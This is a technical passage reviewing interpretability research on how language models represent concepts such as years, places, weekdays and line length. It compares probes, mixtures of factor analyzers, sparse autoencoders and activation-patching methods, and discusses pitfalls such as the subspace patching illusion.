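Modell applied the probe to two data sets that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had assembled for an earlier study. One has 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other has 17,381 places in the United States. Modell trained the probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half.

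For time, the most readable function at every layer was almost exactly the year. Earlier linear probes for the year had therefore found the main coordinate but missed the others. To get readouts that separate decades, Modell rotated the first five functions at layer 16 so that each was close to zero over most of the period. These readouts had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on new titles, so they do separate the decades, but imprecisely.

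For places, the most readable function was more readable than either latitude or longitude, and three functions stood out from the rest at every layer. After rotation, many of the first 32 functions were high in a single state and low elsewhere. This suggests that the model stores which state a place is in as well as its position on the map. Part of the fitted surface's shape may come from clusters, which a smooth function can fit without showing that they are clusters.

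To test whether the model uses the curve of years, Modell fitted a three-dimensional version at each layer and steered with it. The experiment used 1,400 held-out works, 200 from each decade, and a prompt that led the model to give the release date. Modell replaced the activation x at the last token of the title with x + 100·φ(z) for each target year z, one layer at a time, for a total of 2,240 interventions per prompt. Modell measured an intervention's effectiveness by the probability the model gave to years within two of the target.

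Steering moved the model's answers towards the target years, though how well this worked depended strongly on the target and on the decade of the work. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when Modell steered towards the 1950s. These results are good evidence that the model uses something in the fitted subspace.

These results are weaker evidence for the curve itself. If activations were sums of the kind the probe assumes, changing the year from z₀ to z would mean subtracting φ(z₀) and adding φ(z) once. Modell left φ(z₀) in place and added 100φ(z), which probably takes the activation far from any that the model produces naturally. Modell also compared the edited runs with unedited ones, not with steering along a straight line in the same subspace, so the experiment can't rule out that a straight line would have worked as well.

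## Finding regions without labels

The methods so far need a label for every example, such as a song's release year, so they can only fit concepts that a researcher already has in mind. Unsupervised methods look for structure in the activations of ordinary text, and the researcher works out afterwards what each piece represents. Some divide activation space into regions, while others break each activation into a sum of directions.

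### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A single ellipsoid fits a ring of weekdays badly, but many small ellipsoids along the ring fit it better. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fit thousands of these ellipsoids at once using a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s.

The model has K components. To generate an activation, it picks component k with probability π_k and computes

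x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the component's centroid and z is a list of R numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The R columns of W_k, called loadings, are directions in activation space. The noise is independent for every coordinate, with variances Ψ that all components share. Each component is therefore a Gaussian with covariance W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ, shaped like an ellipsoid that can be long in R directions and is usually thin in the rest. A full covariance matrix for activations of 4,096 numbers has more than 8 million distinct entries, while ten loadings have 40,960, which makes it practical to use thousands of components.

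The probability that an activation came from component k is the component's responsibility for it:

r_k(x) = π_k p_k(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x)

where p_k is the density of the k-th Gaussian. Because this takes the shape of each region into account, the nearest centroid doesn't always win. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the noise variance is 1, and there are two equally common components. One has its centroid at (0, 0) and the loading (2, 0), and the other has its centroid at (6, 0) and the loading (0, 2). The point (4, 0) is closer to the second centroid. Along the horizontal axis, however, the first component has a variance of 5 and the second a variance of 1, so the squared distances in standard deviations are 16/5 = 3.2 and 4/1 = 4. The two ellipses have the same area, so the first component's responsibility is e^(−1.6) / (e^(−1.6) + e^(−2)), or 0.60.

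Once an activation has a component, the model splits it into the centroid and a local offset W_kẑ, where

ẑ = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

For the point (4, 0) and the first component, ẑ is 2 × 4 / (1 + 4) = 1.6. The offset is (3.2, 0), and the remaining 0.8 counts as noise.

Individual loadings have no fixed meaning because replacing W_k with W_kQ, for any rotation Q, leaves the covariance unchanged. The data determine only the subspace that the loadings span.

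Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. They used two layers of each model, about one third and two thirds of the way through, and trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components at each layer. Each component had ten loadings. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. They started from centroids found by k-means, a standard clustering method, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make the activations as probable as possible.

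### Concepts spread over several components

Narrow components cover the contexts of a single word, such as "National", while broad ones cover a theme, such as film genres. In a broad component, the loadings describe variation within the region. In Llama, moving an activation towards the centroid of the film-genre component made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. Adding one loading favoured "fantasy" and "realms", and adding another favoured "detective" and "espionage". Larger mixtures had more narrow components in Gemma, but in Llama most components stayed broad even in a mixture of 32,000 components.

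A theme often extends over several components. Llama, for example, has separate components for happiness and surprise in a neighbourhood of components about emotions. To measure how common this is, Shafran and colleagues took 670 components from the 8,000-component mixtures and found the three nearest centroids to each. A language model then judged from sample texts whether each neighbour shared the component's theme. At least one neighbour shared it for 61 percent of the components, at least two for 36 percent, and all three for 20 percent. The paper doesn't give the rate for randomly chosen components, which would make these figures easier to interpret.

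A component therefore usually covers only part of a concept's region, so erasing the happiness component does not erase emotion. Shafran and colleagues collect candidates for the other parts by linking each centroid to its nearest neighbours and following the links outwards, but nothing in the mixture marks where a concept ends. The number of parts probably also depends on how many components the researcher chose. If the components are narrow and many different words express the concept, its parts may not be neighbours.

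### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

The most common unsupervised method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector. The weights z can't be negative, and training keeps all but a few of them at zero. Each direction together with its weight is a feature. An SAE uses one dictionary for the whole of activation space, while a mixture has a separate set of directions for each region.

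Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with both mixtures and SAEs and measured the share of each decomposition that made sense in context, weighting each part by its length. The share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs, but the two kinds of part were tested differently. A language model compared published descriptions of the SAE features with the text. Human annotators assessed the mixtures' local offsets by judging whether an activation had more in common with its nearest neighbours in the region than with the farthest points. A mixture also splits an activation into only two parts, and a pattern is easier to find in a large part than in a small one.

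The researchers write that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the mixtures in all settings, but in their own figures the largest mixture had a lower mean squared error than the SAE in two of the four layers. The errors were 4.48 against 4.60 at layer 18 of Gemma, and 0.004 against 0.023 at layer 8 of Llama. The local offsets matter, since replacing each activation with its nearest k-means centroid gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mixtures'.

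### RAVEL and MCQA

Two benchmarks, RAVEL and MCQA, test whether a method can pick out the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. RAVEL uses facts about entities, such as a city's country, continent and language. The tester runs the model on a prompt about Tokyo, takes the part of the activation that supposedly carries the continent, and copies it into a run on a prompt about Paris. If the method has picked the right part, the model now gives Asia as the continent of Paris but still gives French as its language.

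In multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), the variable is the position of the correct answer in the list of options. Copying the position from a question whose third option is correct should make the model choose the third option of another question, whatever that option is.

Shafran and colleagues fitted small mixtures to the benchmarks' own training prompts, with 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, rather than using their large mixtures. They then used labels to learn a mask that selects the centroids and loadings to copy, so the localisation depends on labels even though the regions don't. The table gives accuracy in percent. The results for principal component analysis (PCA) and SAEs also use a learned mask. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns a mask over the activation's own values, and distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labels to learn the subspace itself.

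| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | MCQA position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
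| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | MCQA position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat SAEs on every variable, but the SAEs were trained on general text, while the mixtures were fitted to the benchmark's prompts. On RAVEL, the mixtures beat DBM on five of the six tasks but beat DAS only on continents. On MCQA they score far below DAS, and in Llama they also score below PCA. The scores are for the best layer and mixture size, which Shafran and colleagues chose using the same data on which they report the scores.

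In Llama, the mixtures score 81 or 82 percent on continent at almost every layer from 14 to the last, while DBM peaks at 78 and falls to 65. By the last layers, the next word is largely fixed, so the mixtures may be changing the answer there rather than the model's stored information about a city's continent.

To find out which part of the mixture encodes the variables, Shafran and colleagues let the mask select only centroids. In Gemma, this hardly changed the RAVEL scores (86, 64 and 59 percent), but MCQA accuracy fell from 80 to 39 percent. They conclude that an activation's region is enough to identify a city's continent, but that the position of an answer depends on where the activation lies within its region. An editor who looked only at centroids would miss a concept like answer position.

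The reverse test used a single factor analyzer, which has loadings but no separate regions. It matched the mixtures on RAVEL but reached only about 35 percent on MCQA in both models. The RAVEL results therefore don't show whether regions are the right description, because the variables are equally easy to find with centroids alone or with no regions. MCQA seems to give better evidence for regions, though the single analyzer may have failed there because it had too few loadings. PCA has no regions either, and it scored 78 and 74 percent.

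### Steering towards a centroid

A centroid is a location, so Shafran and colleagues steer by moving an activation part of the way towards it:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

In a trial on Gemma, adding the centroid to the activation instead, as with a steering vector, lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.12.

For the main test, they picked 250 centroids or SAE features at random for each layer and method. They steered the models at a range of strengths while generating continuations of the words "I think that", with eight continuations for each strength. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The final score for each centroid or feature is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best strength. This mean is close to zero if either rating is.

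In Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for SAE features. In Llama it was about a third higher, though layer 8 was an exception and lowered the average. In most settings, centroids also did better than steering vectors made by subtracting averages. But telling the model in the prompt which concept to discuss worked better than any unsupervised method, as did ReFT-R1, a supervised method that learns a steering direction from labelled examples. Mixtures with more components were not consistently better than smaller ones.

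The mixtures scored higher because they expressed the concept more strongly. Their text was somewhat less fluent, averaging 0.84 to 0.95 for fluency, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 for the SAEs. The overall scores were low, with the mixtures averaging 0.24 out of a possible 2 in the Gemma trial. SAE features averaged 0.195, so the gap between the averages was much smaller than the gap between the medians. Each method was also tested on its own concepts, and a broad theme such as films may be easier to bring into a sentence than the narrower content of many SAE features.

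The choice of prompt is a bigger limitation for editing. Moving an activation halfway to a centroid removes half of everything the activation contained. The prompt "I think that" carries almost no information that could be lost, so the test couldn't detect damage to other concepts.

### How SAE features cover a curve

Two directions span the plane of a circle, but an SAE can't use negative weights, so two features can reach only the wedge between their directions. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle. One with two features shifted the circle with its constant vector b and used both features for every point. One with ten features spread their directions around the circle and used only some of them for each point. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement because it keeps fewer features active at a time.

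The ten directions have no natural positions around the circle, so another training run may arrange them differently. Each feature also covers only an arc of the circle, and increasing its weight moves the activation in a straight line off the circle.

Engels and colleagues turned this behaviour into a search method. If many features crowd around one circle, neighbouring features point in similar directions, so the circle should show up as a cluster. They proceed in three steps:

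1. Compute the cosine similarity between every two directions in the dictionary. Link the pairs above a threshold, and treat each connected group as a cluster. (They also used spectral clustering, a standard alternative.)
2. Run activations through the SAE with all features outside the cluster set to zero, and ignore the activations for which no feature in the cluster is active.
3. Reduce the results to a few principal components. Look for shapes by eye, or rank the clusters by the two indices of irreducibility.

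They applied this to existing SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 and to their own SAEs for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B, each with 65,536 features. They found the weekday and month circles this way, along with a circle of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 only. The ranking depends on how one combines the two indices. With a different rule, the weekdays and years stayed near the top, but the months dropped from 28th to 105th out of 1,000. Someone who didn't already expect a circle of months could easily have missed it at that rank.

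In a synthetic test with two circles in ten dimensions, the method recovered both almost exactly. But each point lay on only one circle, whereas real activations usually contain several concepts at once.

Engels and colleagues tested the weekday plane from layer 8 of Mistral by using it to change the starting day in questions such as "two days from Monday". They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the target answer, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The plane from the SAE reached −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted with labels. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the SAE plane reached −2.32 and the labelled plane 0.03, apparently because the labelled plane had captured something specific to layer 8. This is one task in one model, but it shows that a plane found without labels can be good enough for an edit,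 and may transfer better between layers.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

The toy circles show how an SAE can cover a curve, but not how well SAEs do this in practice. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the question at Goodfire. They assume that an activation is a sum of points on several concept manifolds, and they distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent one of these manifolds:

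- In *capture*, the same small group of features represents every point. The group has as many features as the manifold's flat subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle.
- In *shattering*, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and features for different stretches are rarely active together.
- In *dilution*, many features with overlapping stretches are active, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

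They prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, reconstruction is accurate, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, this limit is one third. If seven weekday directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, so the theorem doesn't cover a dictionary with one direction per day. It also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active features, which a trained SAE only approximates.

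Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four shapes present at a time. They trained SAEs with 512 features and varied the number active at once from 3 to 25. Capture was best with about four active features, and dilution began when more were active.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. The test concepts included weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. For each concept, they added features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If the SAEs captured the concept, the explained variance would level off once the number of features reached the dimension of the concept's subspace. The average over concepts and designs kept rising well past that point, so the SAEs were in dilution.

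For example, in most of the SAEs, some features for years respond to the last digit, so they are active for one year in every ten, while others carry information about the decade. Removing the features for 1987 would therefore also affect 1977 and 1997, as well as other years in the 1980s.

SAEs with different designs divided the concepts differently, and their directions matched poorly. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs' outputs only on activations from one manifold, the outputs matched well. The SAEs share the shape that their features describe together, so anyone editing a concept should look for groups of features.

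### Grouping features by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues argue that cosine similarity is the wrong way to find these groups. Features that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and features for distant stretches can point in very different directions. They group features by when they are active instead, with a model from physics called the Ising model. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a pattern of active features is then

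p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs. The numbers h account for how often each feature is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct tie between two features once the model has taken all the others into account. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features for Monday and Thursday should exclude each other, so a strongly negative coupling can also be a sign that two features belong to the same concept.

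One comparison of ways to group features used labels to pick the three best features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperatures). Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity didn't separate them.

The test used only nine features, and taking just three per concept puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circle using cosine similarity. On a perfect circle, the directions for Monday, Wednesday and Saturday all have negative similarities to one another. With all seven days present, the method of Engels and colleagues would still put these three in one cluster, because Tuesday links Monday to Wednesday and the other days link them to Saturday. Unlike grouping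 by activity, their method needs a dictionary that covers the circle without large gaps.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a whole SAE and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. This group remains a candidate concept manifold until someone tests it with an intervention. Bhalla and colleagues warn that features that respond to several things blur the groups, and they regard the method as a workaround until methods exist that look for manifolds directly.

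### What each method gives an editor

A mixture gives an editor locations, a flat patch around each location, and a probability density. The density helps check an edit, because an edited activation with a very low density is unlike any that the training text produced. The responsibilities alone don't show this, since they add up to 1 even for an activation that fits no component well. A chain of neighbouring patches can also approximate a curve that no single direction follows.

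Locations describe whole activations, which is a weakness when a text contains several concepts. If texts mention a weekday and a month independently, a mixture that gives each combination its own centroid needs 7 × 12 = 84 centroids. Moving towards the centroid for "Monday in June" changes the month as well as the day. An SAE needs only 19 features, because it can add one of 7 weekday features to one of 12 month features. Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this for methods that rebuild activations as weighted averages of fixed points. When several concepts are present, these points generally lie near the combined activations and away from the individual concept manifolds. The proof doesn't fully apply to a mixture of factor analyzers, whose local offsets can absorb some of the variation.

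SAE features are better suited to removing a concept, because an editor can subtract one feature's contribution without changing the other terms of the sum. Some methods for removing concepts from image models and from a model's weights rely on this. To remove a curved concept, the editor first has to assemble the whole group of features that represents it, and a missing feature leaves part of the curve in place. Shafran and colleagues tested only insertion and copying, so there is no direct comparison on removal.

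The two methods may also differ in how much of an activation they describe. Bhalla and colleagues list a model called "MFA", presumably a mixture of factor analyzers, that explained about 55 percent of the variance at layer 19 of Llama, compared with 84 percent or more for their standard SAEs. Shafran and colleagues found a much smaller gap at layer 22 of the same model, with errors of 0.045 for the largest mixture and 0.038 for the SAE. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction loses whatever the method fails to describe, but an editor can keep that part by adding a change to the original activation instead.

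Both methods still need some labels. A cluster of features can reveal a circle, but replacing Monday with Thursday requires knowing where each day lies on it. Engels and colleagues used labelled prompts to find these positions, even when the plane came from an SAE.

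## Testing whether the model uses the region

GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, but it can hardly calculate with them. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?", and it answered 8 correctly, while random guessing would get about 7. It answered 10 of 144 similar questions about months. A probe can therefore fit the circle well in a model that doesn't use it for calendar arithmetic.

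Some information in a network's activations can't affect its output. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that expands an activation from 768 numbers to 3,072, then multiplies it by a matrix that brings it back to 768. The matrix's nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on the result, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. A probe could read a concept perfectly along one of these directions even though no later component could use it.

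A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept. For example, a probe for release year might detect genre. An intervention breaks such correlations because the researcher changes one quantity and leaves the rest of the run alone.

### Activation patching

The standard intervention is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that can name the cities of famous landmarks:

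1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as a layer or an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activation of that component with the stored one.
3. Look at the output. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Replacing the whole activation transfers everything in it, so a success doesn't show which part mattered. To test a fitted direction or plane, researchers replace only the part of the activation that lies in it. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

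b + (v·a − v·b)v

where a is the stored activation and b is the one it would otherwise have been. The component along v now comes from a, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. Localisation benchmarks such as RAVEL score methods on swaps of this kind.

Researchers can also delete, or ablate, a component by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model uses the component, a swap should produce a particular new answer, but an ablation should only make the model do worse, which almost any damage could do. Ablations therefore need a control, such as deleting a random subspace of the same size.

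There are two common ways to score a swap. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted new answer. The logit difference is the model's raw score, or logit, for one answer minus its logit for another. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it also shows shifts too small to change the answer.

### Interventions on the weekday and month circles

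Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better than GPT-2 on the calendar questions. Mistral correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama correctly answered 29 and 143. Both models failed on the same sums written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month, one layer at a time. They first reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on an ideal circle. To replace Monday with Thursday, they computed Thursday's place c on that circle and inserted the activation

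x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, W reduces an activation to the five components, P is the probe, and P⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which turns a position on the circle back into five components. So they started from the average activation and moved it until the probe placed it at Thursday.

The rest of the activation was an average, so it held no second copy of "Monday" that later layers could use instead. The patch also contained only Thursday's label and nothing from a real run on Thursday. If the answer changes as predicted, the position on the circle must have been enough to change it.

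Engels and colleagues substituted every other starting day or month in each question, for a total of 294 patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, patching only the circle had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a real prompt with the substituted day or month. The evidence was clearest for weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token.

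Patching the circle also usually worked better than copying all five principal components, but the comparison isn't fair. The five-component patch kept the rest of the original activation, including any other trace of the original day, while the circle patch replaced the rest with an average.

In another experiment, on layer 5 of Mistral, they moved the activation across the plane, at 100 angles and at distances of up to twice the circle's radius from the centre. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. This fits Olah's view that each day has its own ray. However, the experiments don't explain how the models add two days to Monday, or why Mistral gets 18 of the 49 weekday questions wrong.

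### How a model keeps track of line length

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) follows a curve through several steps of the computation that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model put the line breaks in the right places with high probability.

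A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the number of characters in the line so far with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variance.

They tested this six-dimensional subspace in two ways. First, they deleted the main dimensions of the curve and compared the effect with deleting random subspaces of the same size. Deleting the curve's dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Second, they used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters out of a limit of about 50, so the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. They subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for another count, at the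 last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Attention heads then compare the count with the line width. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The model stores line width at the line breaks, on a similar curve. In the model's main activations, the directions for the two quantities have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 between a count and a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

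Suppose, to simplify, that counts and widths both lie on a circle at 2 degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100. A head that turns counts forward by 16 degrees brings the two together, and it does the same for a count of 72 and a width of 80, so it responds when eight characters remain, whatever the line width. This wouldn't work if counts lay on a straight line through the origin. Linear operations could only stretch them, and the match between query and key would be the product of count and width, which has no peak near the end of a line of text.

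One such head doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model has several, each with a different offset, and their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that distinguishes counts across the whole range. Gurnee and colleagues repeated both tests on these two dimensions and got similar results. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary ranked a position with a line break above one without in 91 percent of comparisons.

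The researchers also used the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the heads that count characters attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which it had given a 79 percent probability. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had a moderate effect. Insertions that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This test changes only the text, so it doesn't depend on activations that the model never produces by itself.

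Their first attempt, using only probes and patching, failed. They had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent separately, and they hadn't expected to find line width only at the line breaks. A patching experiment can test only the variables a researcher has thought of. They learned what to look for from sparse features, but they still didn't establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

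### Stable regions

A patch can also fail because it is too small. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer and replaced A with points on the straight line between them:

A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1

They ran the remaining layers on each point and measured the distance between the last layer's activation and its original value. If the network responded evenly, this distance would grow in proportion to α.

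Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the distance hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then levelled off. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches *stable regions*. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost evenly. They interpret this to mean that both activations lie in one region.

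They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models responded almost evenly. Other model families except Gemma gave similar results. The regions also seem to be large. A path between two prompts usually crossed one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched sign along the way.

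Janiak and colleagues suggest that the stable regions follow differences in meaning, but their examples also fit regions that group activations by what the model will predict. One of their "dissimilar" pairs ends in "to call her" and "to call him", which are close in meaning but lead the model to predict different next words. A stable region may therefore differ from a concept region, which groups activations by what the input contains.

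A single small step is therefore an unreliable test of a concept. It may have no effect, even if later layers use the direction, because the activation is still inside its stable region. A slightly larger step may cross the boundary and change the output completely. Researchers should try a range of step sizes, and a sensible maximum is the difference between one natural value and another.

### The subspace patching illusion

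A successful patch can be misleading too, because it may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds the input, but it is *causally disconnected*, meaning that changing it never affects the output. The unit h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

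Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5, where the hidden activation is (5, 0, 5), into a run with x = 1, where it is (1, 0, 1).

| Direction of the patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations have components 5/√2 and 1/√2 along it, a difference of 4/√2. Adding (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference comes from h₁, but the patch also changes h₂, which can change the output. Judged by the output, this patch is as good as the one along h₃, but no input produces the activation (3, 2, 1).

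The same direction can make a concept look erased when it isn't. Patching from x = 0 into x = 1 gives activations of (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0. The unit h₃ still passes on the 1, but h₂ now cancels it. If a later edit disturbed h₂, the concept would affect the output again.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. According to an earlier study by Wang and co-authors, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether that name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to pick the name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

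Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position inside that MLP and another in the main activation after layer 8. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

| What the patch replaced | Inside the MLP | Main activation |
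|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

Inside the MLP, removing the part in the nullspace eliminates most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the main activation, where the "later components" are the three heads that mainly pick the name, all three patches have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that worked after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information about a concept. They found similar directions for facts about landmarks, which casts doubt on using localisation to choose which weights to edit.

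### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that the test of removing the nullspace part would also reject the correct direction in the tiny network. Removing that part from (0, 0, 1), the direction of h₃, leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

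This result depends on the vector's length, which is 0.45 rather than 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector to length 1, and claim that this makes the result worse. But a patch along the rescaled vector gives an output of exactly 5, so the correct direction passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and what remains of any other direction points along it. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

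Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction inside the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same signal, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. In the experiments on landmarks, they had also fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce one particular answer.

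Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and got almost the same results as the original, with accuracy of about 70 percent in the main activation and 4 percent inside the MLP. The two groups disagree mostly about how to describe the result. Another description is that the MLP contains two directions for name position that normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely that so many MLPs would contain signals that cancel almost exactly.

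A patch that separates the two directions can produce activations that the model wouldn't produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations but influences behaviour after an intervention. Activating a hidden pathway can undermine a claim about how the model normally works, though some departures from natural activations are harmless.

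### Checks on a successful patch

Several checks make this kind of error less likely:

- *Patch the main activation between layers.* Everything that later layers receive from earlier ones at that token passes through it, whereas information can bypass a single MLP.
- *Patch the whole component as well.* If one direction has an effect but the whole component has none, the direction may depend on a dormant pathway.
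- *Remove the part that later components can't read.* Rescale what is left to length 1 and repeat the patch. The effect should stay about the same.
- *Use new prompts for the test.* Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence patterns, and found that a direction fitted to only a few names can overfit.
- *Compare the patched activation with natural ones.* In the tiny network, (3, 2, 1) stands out because h₂ is otherwise always zero. In a real model, a density fitted to natural activations can help.
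- *Find out which components write and read the direction.* In GPT-2, the direction in the main activation had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-picking heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Engels and colleagues patched the main activation, which makes the illusion less likely for the weekday circle. But they replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average, so the patched activations may still be unusual. The line-length study has broader support because it combines a random control, a traced pathway and a prediction about ordinary text.

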